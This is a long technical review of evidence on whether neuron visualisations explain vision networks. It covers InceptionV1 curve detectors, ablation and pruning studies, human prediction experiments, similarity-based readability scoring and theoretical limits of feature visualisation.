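| Feature use | Later units that rely on it respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces | What the unit does |
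| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand reproduce the unit's responses | What drives the unit |

Only the last three arguments rely on the connections between neurons, and only the argument from use directly addresses the objection that readable units are unimportant. The other six would be just as strong if every weight leading out of the curve detectors were set to zero.

For the first argument, the team repeated the optimisation with a term that rewarded differences between the images, and every image still showed curves. If the unit had responded about equally to curves and to something unrelated, the images would probably have shown both.

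Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for unit 3b:379, without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The sample included a fixed number of photographs from each range of activation, so it had plenty of strong responses even though these are rare. Photographs that activated the unit strongly nearly always had a curve in the right orientation. Weaker responses tended to come from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly rotated.

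The result is less clear when we consider how often each level of activation occurs. The unit fires in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses were to images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. The team argued that strong responses should count for more, and weighted each response by its size, so that one response of 1,000 counts as much as a hundred responses of 10. Curves and imperfect curves then made up 55% of the unit's activity. The team attributed the other 45% to labelling mistakes and noisy images, which is plausible, but that is a large share to explain this way.

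Photographs can also mislead because an activation is a single number, which doesn't show what part of the image caused it. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated 3b:379 showed clocks. To rule out that the neuron was detecting clocks, the team multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to 3b:379, which gives the unit's exact contribution to the neuron's total input. Pictures made from these contributions traced curves in the photographs, including subtle ones that Cammarata had missed.

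Drawn curves are a stronger test because they contain no clocks or other objects. The best ones raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, while straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect. Colour and brightness hardly mattered. But barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are more fragile than the name "curve detector" suggests.

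Rotating the photographs tests the whole family of curve detectors. As the photographs turned, each detector gradually stopped firing and the one tuned to the next orientation started. A unit that responded to an object at any orientation would have kept firing.

### From early curves to circles

The layer before, mixed3a, contains simpler curve detectors. The connection from one of these to a full detector is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. For a full detector with orientation $\theta$ at position $p$, the total before the cut-off at zero is

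$$z_\theta(p) = b + \sum_{\phi}\sum_{\delta} W_{\theta\phi}(\delta)\,a_\phi(p+\delta) + u(p)$$

Here $a_\phi$ is the activation of the early detector with orientation $\phi$, $\delta$ runs over the 25 positions in the grid, and $W_{\theta\phi}(\delta)$ is the weight at each position. $b$ is a learned constant, and $u(p)$ is the input from line detectors and everything else.

Olah and colleagues found that when the two orientations match, there are strong positive weights along an arc shaped like the curve that the full detector responds to. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. Each point on a matching curve therefore adds to the total, while each point on a curve bending the other way subtracts from it.

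Suppose five of the 25 positions lie on the arc, with weights of +1 from the matching early detector and −1 from the opposite one. A curve that makes the matching detector fire at 2 in all five positions adds 10 to the total. A straight line that touches the arc at one point might add only 2. A curve bending the wrong way subtracts 10, so the full detector probably stays at zero.

The weights follow the same pattern for other orientations, rotated to fit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show this in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* for four curve detectors at right angles to one another. They acknowledge choosing these four for their clean weights and even spacing. They also simplified the computation in the grids by multiplying two sets of weights together and ignoring the cut-off at zero that InceptionV1 applies between them.

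Full curve detectors feed a detector for large circles in the next layer, mixed4a, whose weights fit the curves together around a centre. A related unit, which Olah and colleagues call an evolute detector, responds to curves that face away from the middle. They found the same arrangement on a smaller scale in earlier layers, where small curve detectors feed a small circle detector. Spiral detectors and detectors for curved three-dimensional surfaces also take input from curve detectors.

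The weights from curve detectors to later neurons are direct evidence that curve detectors affect those neurons. If a curve detector's activation falls by 3 and its weight to a circle detector is 2, the circle detector's total input falls by 6. The other neurons in the curve detector's layer don't change in response, so the compensation that complicates ablation can't interfere at this step.

It is only one step, though, and the circle detector might have little influence on the final scores. The deletions by Ranadive and colleagues suggest that some readable units in the early and middle layers of a finished network can be removed with little effect. The argument from unimportance also compares readable units with unreadable ones. The seven arguments include no such comparison, so at most they refute the stronger claim that readable units do nothing.

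The older deletion studies also don't show whether curve detectors matter to the network. Curves appear on clocks, cups and wheels, so a curve detector, like an edge detector, would probably score low for class selectivity.

### The connections left out of the diagram

A circuit diagram shows only a few of a unit's connections. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything besides curves would make curve detectors fire, but conceded that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. Small weights can add up, since 400 weights of 0.05 contribute as much as 20 weights of 1 if all the inputs are equally active.

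Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies leaving these connections out. They chose 60 units at random from each of several networks, including AlexNet and an Inception network. For each unit, they scored every earlier connection by multiplying the signal it carried by the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to that signal. They deleted the connections with the lowest scores, without retraining, and compared the unit's responses to 2,000 photographs before and after.

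Many units needed very few of their connections. For one unit in AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 connections leading to it through the earlier layers were enough to produce responses that correlated closely with the originals. Some units kept their responses when only 0.1% of the connections remained, but the responses of others deteriorated quickly as connections were removed.

Hamblin and colleagues chose the units at random, so they couldn't have favoured ones with clear meanings. Their results support drawing small circuits, provided that somebody checks each one. The correlation could be high over 2,000 photographs even if the deleted connections matter for some unusual input. The method also measures only how earlier layers drive a unit, so it doesn't show whether the unit matters later in the network.

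### Curve detectors written by hand

The seventh argument is the most demanding test of whether the team understood the wiring. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe artificial curve detectors. They set the weights by hand, from their understanding of the method, instead of copying them from InceptionV1. Olah said in the 2020 talk that a small Python program had filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. There are around 50,000 weights.

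The design builds curve detectors in stages. Filters that respond to short edges feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the full curve detectors. A short program can specify so many weights because most units in each family are rotated copies of one another, so one rule covers them.

Cammarata and colleagues tested the artificial detectors on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the detectors responded much like the natural ones. The artificial detectors were less robust to changes in colour and texture, which have little effect on the natural ones.

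Someone who had misread what the units respond to, or how earlier layers produce that response, would be unlikely to get this result. But the result proves only that the method is sufficient for drawn curves. InceptionV1 may use the same method along with others, and the copy's weakness with colour and texture suggests that it lacks some of the original's mechanisms.

A harder test would be to replace InceptionV1's natural curve detectors with the artificial ones and count how many photographs it still classified correctly. If accuracy did not drop, later layers would need nothing from the natural detectors beyond what the artificial ones supply. Showing that later layers need even that much would require comparing the result with accuracy after deleting the curve detectors altogether.

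### Deleting a detector for heads facing right

Olah and colleagues' most direct evidence about the output comes from a unit that detects dog heads. A large part of ImageNet consists of dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs. The team traced one circuit through four layers and found separate pathways for heads facing left and right, each of which inhibits the other. Later units combine the two pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

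Some intermediate units detect a head together with a neck. Their input weights for a head are positive only on the side where the head belongs. Olah reported in the 2020 talk that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify right-facing animals.

This is stronger evidence of importance than the curve detectors' wiring, because it concerns the network's answers. It also resembles a prediction, because the unit's meaning implies which images should be classified less accurately. These images cut across classes, since any breed can face right. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the bed unit, they first found the classes most affected and then judged whether these made sense.

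As with the bed unit, an average can hide such an effect. Suppose a deletion lowers accuracy only on right-facing dogs, by 20 points. If half of all dog photographs show the dog facing right, and dogs make up a tenth of the test images, accuracy falls by 10 points on dogs and by 1 point overall.

The result takes up one line on a slide, with no figures. A convincing version would give the error rates for animals facing left and for those facing right, and compare them with the effect of deleting other units of similar activity. *Zoom In* promised a later article that would test its theory of the dog-head circuit by editing the circuit's weights. Until somebody publishes such measurements, the head detector is only a promising example.

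### The "causal link"

Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation "establishes a causal link", because the optimisation adds everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. They meant that the neuron responds to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to accompany curves in photographs. This is nearly right for optimised images, since changing the pixels does change the activation, but some of what appears in the image comes from the regulariser.

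A full causal account of the unit's part in classification needs a second link. The effect of a small change to a pixel $x$ on a class score $f$, by way of a unit with activation $a$, is the product

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Feature visualisation uses only the second factor, which depends on the image. That factor may be large for curves in an optimised image while something else makes the unit fire in an ordinary photograph, so the team also needed dataset examples.

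Their wording sometimes confused what makes a neuron fire with how the network uses it. They described dataset examples as testing "the neuron's use in practice", but photographs that make a neuron fire are further evidence of what activates it.

Olah was more cautious in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), when an audience member asked about the pictures. Olah compared them to variable names in a computer program, which are suggestive and easier to remember than "4c:447", and said they were not decisive evidence of what a neuron does. In this comparison, the weights are the program's instructions. Olah still maintained that the pictures "provide certain kinds of causal evidence". The comparison with variable names was already in the 2020 talk, so the later statement is mainly a change of emphasis, but it is weaker than "establishes a causal link".

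### Units chosen for being clear

Olah and colleagues admitted that the seven arguments don't rule out rare cases where something other than a curve makes curve detectors fire. They claimed that any such stimuli must be rare or produce weaker responses, and thought the evidence met the standards of neuroscience.

Critics can still object that the team picked an easy case, because animal brains have curve detectors too and it is easy to guess why a vision system would need them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) acknowledges that curve detectors are unsurprising and examines a family of units that few people would have predicted. These units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They probably help to find the edges of objects when the background is out of focus.

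According to Olah and colleagues, all seven arguments work for this family with small adjustments. This answers the objection that the method works only when researchers already know what to look for. However, researchers also hand-picked this second family, and the results for these two families don't show how many units in the network would pass the same tests.

Olah and colleagues also trained a new network, forcing half its units to come in 16 rotated copies. It developed its own curve detectors, along with counterparts of several other neuron families from InceptionV1. They counted this as a successful prediction and as some protection against fooling themselves. The network classified images very badly, so the result is better evidence that curve detectors form readily than that a good classifier needs them.

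### Missing curve detectors

The ten units did not cover the full range of orientations. When the team plotted the units' responses to drawn curves, they found two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team thought that "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two different orientations, partly filled the gaps.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found directions that respond to curves at several of the missing orientations. Studying one unit at a time could not reveal these features. Gorton also broke down unit 359 in mixed3b, a double curve detector, into three main features, two that responded to single curves and one that responded to both. When Gorton retrained the autoencoder with stronger pressure to use few features, the two single-curve features grew stronger and the double one weaker, which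 suggests that the unit mixes two separate curve features. Gorton presents these as examples, without a systematic count.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue that the curve detectors and Gorton's directions both give a "fractured view" of a single feature. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses blocks of several directions instead of single directions. One block responded to curves in every orientation.

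As they rotated a drawn curve through a full circle, the block's contribution to the layer's activity, $m(\theta)$, traced a closed loop. Apart from a constant, three kinds of wave describe most of it:

$$m(\theta) \approx \sum_{\omega=1}^{3}\big(c_\omega\cos\omega\theta + d_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

where each $c_\omega$ and $d_\omega$ is a direction in the layer. The first wave repeats once per full turn and carries 59% of the variation. The second, with 18%, is the same for a curve and for that curve turned upside down. The third repeats every 120 degrees and has 12%. Fel and colleagues gave the block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, so they also compared the result with a random baseline to check that the pattern was not simply a product of that freedom.

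On this account, each of the ten original pictures correctly shows what activates its unit, but together they make one continuous feature look like ten separate ones. The evidence again concerns how the layer represents curves, and doesn't establish whether later units, such as the circle detectors, use the whole loop or only parts of it.

Feature visualisation can still be useful if features take this form, because a researcher can optimise images for a series of points within a block. Fel and colleagues did this in DINOv3, a newer vision model, for a block that responds to cabbages and cauliflowers. As they moved the target point through the block, the images changed smoothly from leaves to florets.

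## Whether people can predict a unit's response from its visualisation

Olah's team believed that feature visualisation "establishes a causal link" between curves and the units that fire for them. If a picture shows what drives a unit, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to other images. Since 2020, a group at the University of Tübingen has been testing whether people can make these predictions.

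### Optimised pictures against photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues began by asking participants to pick which of two photographs activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly. The other photograph activated it very weakly. Nine reference images on one side of the screen showed what activated the unit most, and nine on the other side showed what activated it least. These were either optimised pictures, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or other photographs. In a third condition, participants saw no reference images.

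Ten participants answered 82% of the questions correctly with feature visualisations, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with no reference images. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

Units hand-picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier to predict than random ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, with 23 people, those who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. When the group repeated the main comparison online with 260 people, the gap widened to 84% against 65%.

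One could object that the task favours photographs, because the images to be judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but a participant could still succeed by matching one clock to nine other clocks, without realising that the unit responds to curves.

### Covering part of a photograph

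The group's next experiment makes this kind of matching less useful. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. They tried every position for the patch and kept two copies of each photograph, one with the lowest activation and one with the highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

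Suppose a unit responds to dogs' heads and the photograph shows a dog on a lawn. A patch over the head greatly reduces the activation, while a patch over the grass hardly changes it. To answer, the participant has to know which part of the photograph matters, not just that the unit responds to photographs of dogs.

The experiment used 18 randomly chosen units from nine layers of InceptionV1. Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference images:

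- nine optimised pictures
- nine photographs that strongly activated the unit
- five such photographs and four optimised pictures
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no reference images

Participants who saw reference images had to get a full block of practice questions right before they could start. The researchers excluded anyone who failed obvious test questions, always chose the same side or answered implausibly fast. They also checked that the patches hadn't made the photographs too unusual for the network, and found that its top five predictions for the covered and uncovered versions overlapped in 97.8% of cases.

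Participants chose correctly 68% of the time, plus or minus 4 points, when shown optimised pictures (the paper's results section gives 67%). Their accuracy was 60%, plus or minus 3 points, with no reference images, and 66% to 67% with the three alternatives to optimised pictures, which included ordinary photographs. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others.

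People did better than chance without any information about the unit because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose patch hid the plainer area, such as blue sky.

### What the small margin means

Optimised pictures raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, removing about a fifth of the mistakes people made without them. Photographs removed nearly as many. The two results differ by one or two points, but each has a margin of error of at least three points, which gives the difference a margin of about five. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for optimised pictures, though they may still have a small one.

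This casts some doubt on the argument in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates what causes a unit to fire from what accompanies the cause. If people could see that separation in the visualisations, they should have been better at finding the part of a photograph that affected the unit's response.

A picture helps only if it isolates the cause and people recognise that cause in a photograph. The experiment tests both at once, so its result doesn't show that the pictures fail to isolate the cause.

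The size of the patch is a better reason for caution. Each side was 40% as long as the image's, so the patch covered 16% of the area, enough to hide a dog's whole head in many photographs. Someone who thought the unit detected snouts would often give the same answer as someone who thought it detected heads. Yet optimisation is supposed to show which of the two a unit detects. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed patch limits precision. The visualisations might prove more useful in a test that removed only the snout, or only the fur.

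Lack of effort doesn't explain the crowd's low scores. The study's first two authors, who had designed the task, answered every question in every condition and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, with the same pattern across conditions. Two experts are a very small sample, and they saw the same photographs repeatedly, but their results suggest that knowing how the experiment worked didn't make the pictures more useful.

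The choice of unit mattered more than the kind of reference image. One unit, which apparently responded to yellow and black, was easy to predict in all five conditions. People did worse than chance on another unit.

### Using pictures and photographs together

Defenders of feature visualisation can answer that nobody should use the pictures alone. *Feature Visualization* suggested that optimised pictures and dataset examples work best together, and in the curve detector study they supplied only two of the seven arguments.

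The condition with five photographs and four optimised pictures tested this directly. People did no better in it than in the other conditions, and no worse than with nine photographs. So there is no evidence, at least in this task, that the combination helps people more than photographs alone.

The defenders' answer is still partly convincing, because the participants' task was very different from the work of Olah's team. Participants spent between four and nine seconds on each question. Olah's team spent months on ten units, and used drawn curves and the network's weights to test the ideas they got from the pictures. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a picture is a good starting point for such an investigation. It is stronger evidence against the common practice of printing a picture and naming the unit after it without testing it further.

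### Larger and more accurate networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether newer, larger networks are easier to read than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. A larger network has more units, so it might not need to make one unit respond to several things. The study returned to the first task, with two different photographs, and collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images.

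Neither kind of scale helped. With photographs as reference images, people scored around 80% on every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People did better with photographs than with optimised pictures on every network tested with both. The researchers made no optimised pictures for the vision transformers because they found no method they trusted. Optimised pictures helped more for a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet, but photographs still helped much more.

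Even the 80% overstates how well people can predict a unit's response, because the task used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers also tested slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and was close to chance when they were optimised pictures.

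This is some of the best evidence for the argument from misreading. The pictures gave people some idea of what produces a unit's strongest responses, but almost none of what produces slightly weaker ones. People were also poor at noticing when a picture hadn't helped them. Their confident answers were right more often than their less confident ones for at most two networks with optimised pictures, compared with almost every network with photographs.

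Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that judges how similar two images look. Let $E^+$ be the reference images that activate a unit strongly and $E^-$ those that activate it weakly. For a photograph $q$, the model computes

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

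where $s$ is the photograph's average similarity to a set. The estimated chance of a correct choice between a strong photograph $q^+$ and a weak one $q^-$ is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and gives 0.5 when the two photographs resemble the reference images equally. The constant $\alpha$ adjusts the model's confidence to match people's. Averaged over 20 such choices, the score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, about as high as the noise in the human data allows.

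Zimmermann and colleagues scored the readability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and InceptionV1 scored highest. More accurate networks tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a ResNet-50 that they trained themselves, readability jumped during the first epoch and then declined as accuracy rose. Ranadive and colleagues had found a similar early peak in class selectivity in most of a network of the same type. One possible explanation is that a network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with ones that are harder to recognise.

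This result compares whole networks, so it doesn't support the argument from unimportance. A network can depend heavily on its readable units even if its units are less readable on average. These scores were also measured with photographs as reference images, so they show how readable the units are, not how good their optimised pictures are.

### Neurons that respond to an absence

Even a perfectly legible picture can leave out part of what drives a neuron. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied neurons whose activation rises when something is absent from the image. For example, suppose a neuron's total input is

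$$z = 3c - 2l$$

where $c$ is the activation of a detector for Border Collies and $l$ that of a detector for Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Neither can be negative. A photograph with $c = 2$ and no trace of a Leonberger gives a total of 6. Adding Leonberger features with $l = 2$ brings it down to 2. The image that maximises $z$ contains as much Border Collie and as little Leonberger as possible, so it looks like the picture for an ordinary Border Collie detector. Nothing in it reveals the weight of −2.

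The remedy is to find the image that minimises $z$, measured before the network replaces negative totals with zero. *Feature Visualization* already included minimising images in 2017, but Hesse and colleagues argue that researchers treated them as a technical variation instead of a necessary part of the explanation.

They tested the idea on three ImageNet classifiers. For each unit in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. These were the average activations:

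| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In VGG-19, the least activating patch reduced the unit's activation by about two-thirds, although most of the content that had activated the unit was still in the photograph. A random patch reduced the activation by a tenth. The effect was proportionally even larger in ResNet-50, but modest in the vision transformer.

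In ResNet-50, units that mattered for one class were often suppressed by features of a similar class. One unit responded to Border Collies and was inhibited by Leonbergers, much like the invented neuron above. Hesse and colleagues judged this pattern by eye from examples, but it makes sense because ruling out similar breeds helps identify a dog. The left-facing and right-facing head detectors in InceptionV1, which inhibit each other, are an earlier example.

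The absence of a feature can also affect a network's output. The researchers trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. They then used a standard correction to reduce the patch's influence as evidence of a benign lesion. This seemed to work until they added patches to the malignant lesions, and the network classified only 17% of them as malignant. Its output had still depended on the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Correcting for both the presence and the absence of the patch raised the figure to 43%.

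The human experiments offer some indirect support for showing people both the most and the least activating images. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants tended to do better when they saw both. Participants in the occlusion experiment saw only the most activating images, which may be one reason their scores were so low.

### Testing a proposed meaning on new images

If people misread pictures, their readings can be treated as hypotheses and tested. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates this for neurons near the output of image classifiers. The method first discards neurons whose strongest responses don't stand out from their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, it crops the 20 most activating photographs to the region that activates the neuron, sorts the crops into groups and finds short descriptions that fit each group. An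 image generator then makes new images from each description, and the method counts how many of them activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

Testing descriptions on generated images can rule out one that fits the photographs but is wrong. The photographs that most strongly activated one neuron in an 18-layer ResNet suggested two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", and fitted both. Only 26% of the generated images of beards activated the neuron strongly, compared with 98% of the generated images of curly coats.

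For a 50-layer ResNet, the descriptions passed this test 86% of the time on average, against 58% for the best rival method. Part of that lead comes from the verification step, which discards descriptions that score below average and then recalculates the average. Without that step the figure was 73%, which better reflects the quality of the initial guesses.

A high score has limits as evidence too. An image generator asked for a curly coat will probably draw a whole dog, so the test can bring back the problem that optimisation was designed to remove, which is confusing what makes a neuron fire with what usually appears alongside it. The test also doesn't show whether a description is too narrow, since a neuron that fires for all dogs would pass with the label "poodle". And because the test only counts strong responses, it would never reveal that a Leonberger switches a neuron off.

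Ji and colleagues ablated a neuron that responds to cats' eyes, and the network mainly became worse at recognising members of the cat family. As with the bed unit, the damage matched what the neuron responds to. But this is a single example, and nobody could have predicted from the generated images how much the network relied on the neuron.

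## How a network processes visualisations compared with photographs

When people fail to predict a unit's response from its visualisation, the visualisation may be misleading, or they may have missed what it shows. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) avoided this ambiguity in *Don't trust your eyes* by testing the network without human participants. They fed visualisations back into InceptionV1 and compared the activity in each layer with the activity that photographs cause.

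### Activity layer by layer

The test used visualisations for units in the output layer. Each of these units gives the score for a known class, so nobody has to guess what it responds to. If the visualisation for cats shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

For any two images, Geirhos and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between their activations in a layer. They averaged it over pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs of photographs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs made up of a visualisation and a photograph of its class ($r_{\text{vis}}$). To put every layer on the same scale, they then calculated

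$$S = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 if visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of unrelated things do. For example, if the correlation in a layer is 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of unrelated things, and 0.21 between visualisations and photographs of their class, the score is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1.

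InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and comparing all the test photographs would have taken about 1,800 years. The team therefore used ten random classes, with ten visualisations for each, and a sample of the possible pairs.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a visualisation for cats was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane was. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features, but they expected it to share larger ones, such as paws or wings, and so to score well in the middle layers. They also point out that different paths through the network could still have produced the similar activity in the late layers.

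They offer the comparison as a sanity check for any new visualisation method. Failing it is evidence that a method doesn't show how the network handles photographs, but passing doesn't guarantee that it does. Suppose every cow in the training images stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but could lead people to think the unit detects cows.

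### How much the low scores show

Visualisations look nothing like photographs, so perhaps any unfamiliar image would score badly. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two photographic baselines with other image collections, including one containing no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed photographs of the same unfamiliar class more similarly than it processed visualisations and ImageNet photographs. But each of these pairs of unfamiliar images contained only photographs. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control, because a network might recognise both and still process them differently in its early layers.

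The correlation also covers every activation in a layer, whether or not it affects the class score. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to animals' ears. Some units in an earlier layer were highly active on the photograph's background but contributed nothing to the ear unit's response. A visualisation could lack that background activity and still show what the ear unit responds to. Layout may also lower the correlation. InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 activations, one for each of 64 feature maps at each of 112 × 112 positions, so a picture that repeats a cat's face all over the frame will not match a photograph with one cat in the middle.

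These objections make a score somewhat below 1 unsurprising, but they don't easily explain a score near 0 through two thirds of the network. Results from a second network also suggest that something is wrong with the standard pictures. Görgün and colleagues used the method from *Feature Visualization* to make pictures for the classes of a 50-layer ResNet, then ran the same network on them. It classified only 21.3% of the pictures as the intended class, even though each had been optimised to raise that class's score.

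For output units, this is good evidence for the central premise of the argument from misreading, that what produces a unit's strongest response may differ from what drives it on ordinary inputs. It is weaker evidence about units in early layers, such as the curve detectors, because there are far fewer layers before them in which the processing of the two kinds of image could diverge. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images", which is too broad a conclusion to draw from a test of ten output units in one network.

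### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show patterns unrelated to its normal behaviour. They then proved that a visualisation is almost never guaranteed to be informative without further knowledge of the unit.

The reason is easiest to see with one variable. Suppose two units respond only to the amount of fur in an image, from 0 (none) to 1 (fur everywhere):

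| Amount of fur | Unit A's response | Unit B's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Units A and B both respond most to an image full of fur and least to an image without any, so their visualisations are identical. When an image is half fur, A barely responds while B responds almost at its maximum. Someone who has seen only the visualisations can do no better than guess a response of 0.5, which is wrong by 0.44 for both units, because any other guess would be further off for one of them.

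The theorems generalise this example. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1, and they assume an ideal visualisation, which gives the exact images with the lowest and highest responses and the values of those responses:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

A decoder $D$ is any rule, including a person's judgement, that turns these four things into a prediction for every image. For every unit $f$ and every decoder, there is another function $f'$ with the same visualisation for which

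$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest responses gives the same error, so the images do not guarantee a better prediction. A second theorem shows that no decoder can guarantee success even at the easier task of saying whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Knowing that $f$ is a neural network doesn't reduce the guaranteed error, and neither does knowing that it is the best possible fit to some training data, that its response only rises as the input grows, or that it consists of straight pieces. If $f$ is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, the guaranteed error shrinks from half the range to a quarter.

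Constant functions are complete exceptions, and so are straight lines in one variable, because two points determine a line. A known limit on the slope also helps if it is tight enough. If a response rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1, it must be a straight line. With a limit of 1.2, its value at the halfway point must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 2, that value could be anything from 0 to 1.

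Feature visualisation can fail to distinguish two units even when each computes a simple weighted sum of the same variables. Suppose one unit computes 0.9 times the amount of snout plus 0.1 times the amount of fur, and another has the weights reversed. Both peak when snout and fur are at their maximum, but a snout without fur gives 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

A penalty can solve the problem in this case. If the optimisation subtracts $\lambda$ times the sum of the squares of the two amounts, the best image is proportional to the weights, as it is for a first-layer unit. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first unit's picture has 0.9 of snout and 0.1 of fur, and the second unit's has the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make prediction reliable for functions of this kind. Their theorems concern the maximum without regularisation, which researchers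 rarely use.

### Whether trained units are this unconstrained

The theorems show that interpreting a unit from its optimised picture can't be guaranteed to work, but it may still work in a particular case. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between the theorems and the first Tübingen experiment, in which participants answered 82% of the questions correctly with optimised pictures. A person's way of reading pictures may happen to suit a particular unit, but it would fail for some other function with the same picture, and the person can't tell from the picture which function the network contains.

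How often such misleading functions occur depends on what training tends to produce, which Geirhos and colleagues call an open problem. They argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, as units A and B are. Even so, training may seldom produce such functions.

There is some evidence that real units vary in how close to linear they are. For 84 units of InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues started the optimisation from photographs that already activated the unit strongly. They then measured how sharply the optimisation changed direction over its first steps, which it would not do for a linear unit. People had tended to be worse at predicting the units with sharper turns (rank correlation −0.36). However, a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to people's scores, and the researchers call the finding preliminary.

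Work on animal brains supports the same conclusion. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a computer model of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex to find which of 1.2 million photographs activate each neuron most and least. It describes many neurons whose responses to natural images are graded and roughly linear, shaped by both what excites them and what suppresses them. The two extremes are a good guide to how such a neuron responds to images in between. InceptionV1's curve detectors fit this argument less well. Their responses fall off in an orderly way as a curve rotates, but barely visible changes to an image can shift them by several standard deviations, so a limit on how steeply the responses can change would be too loose to help.

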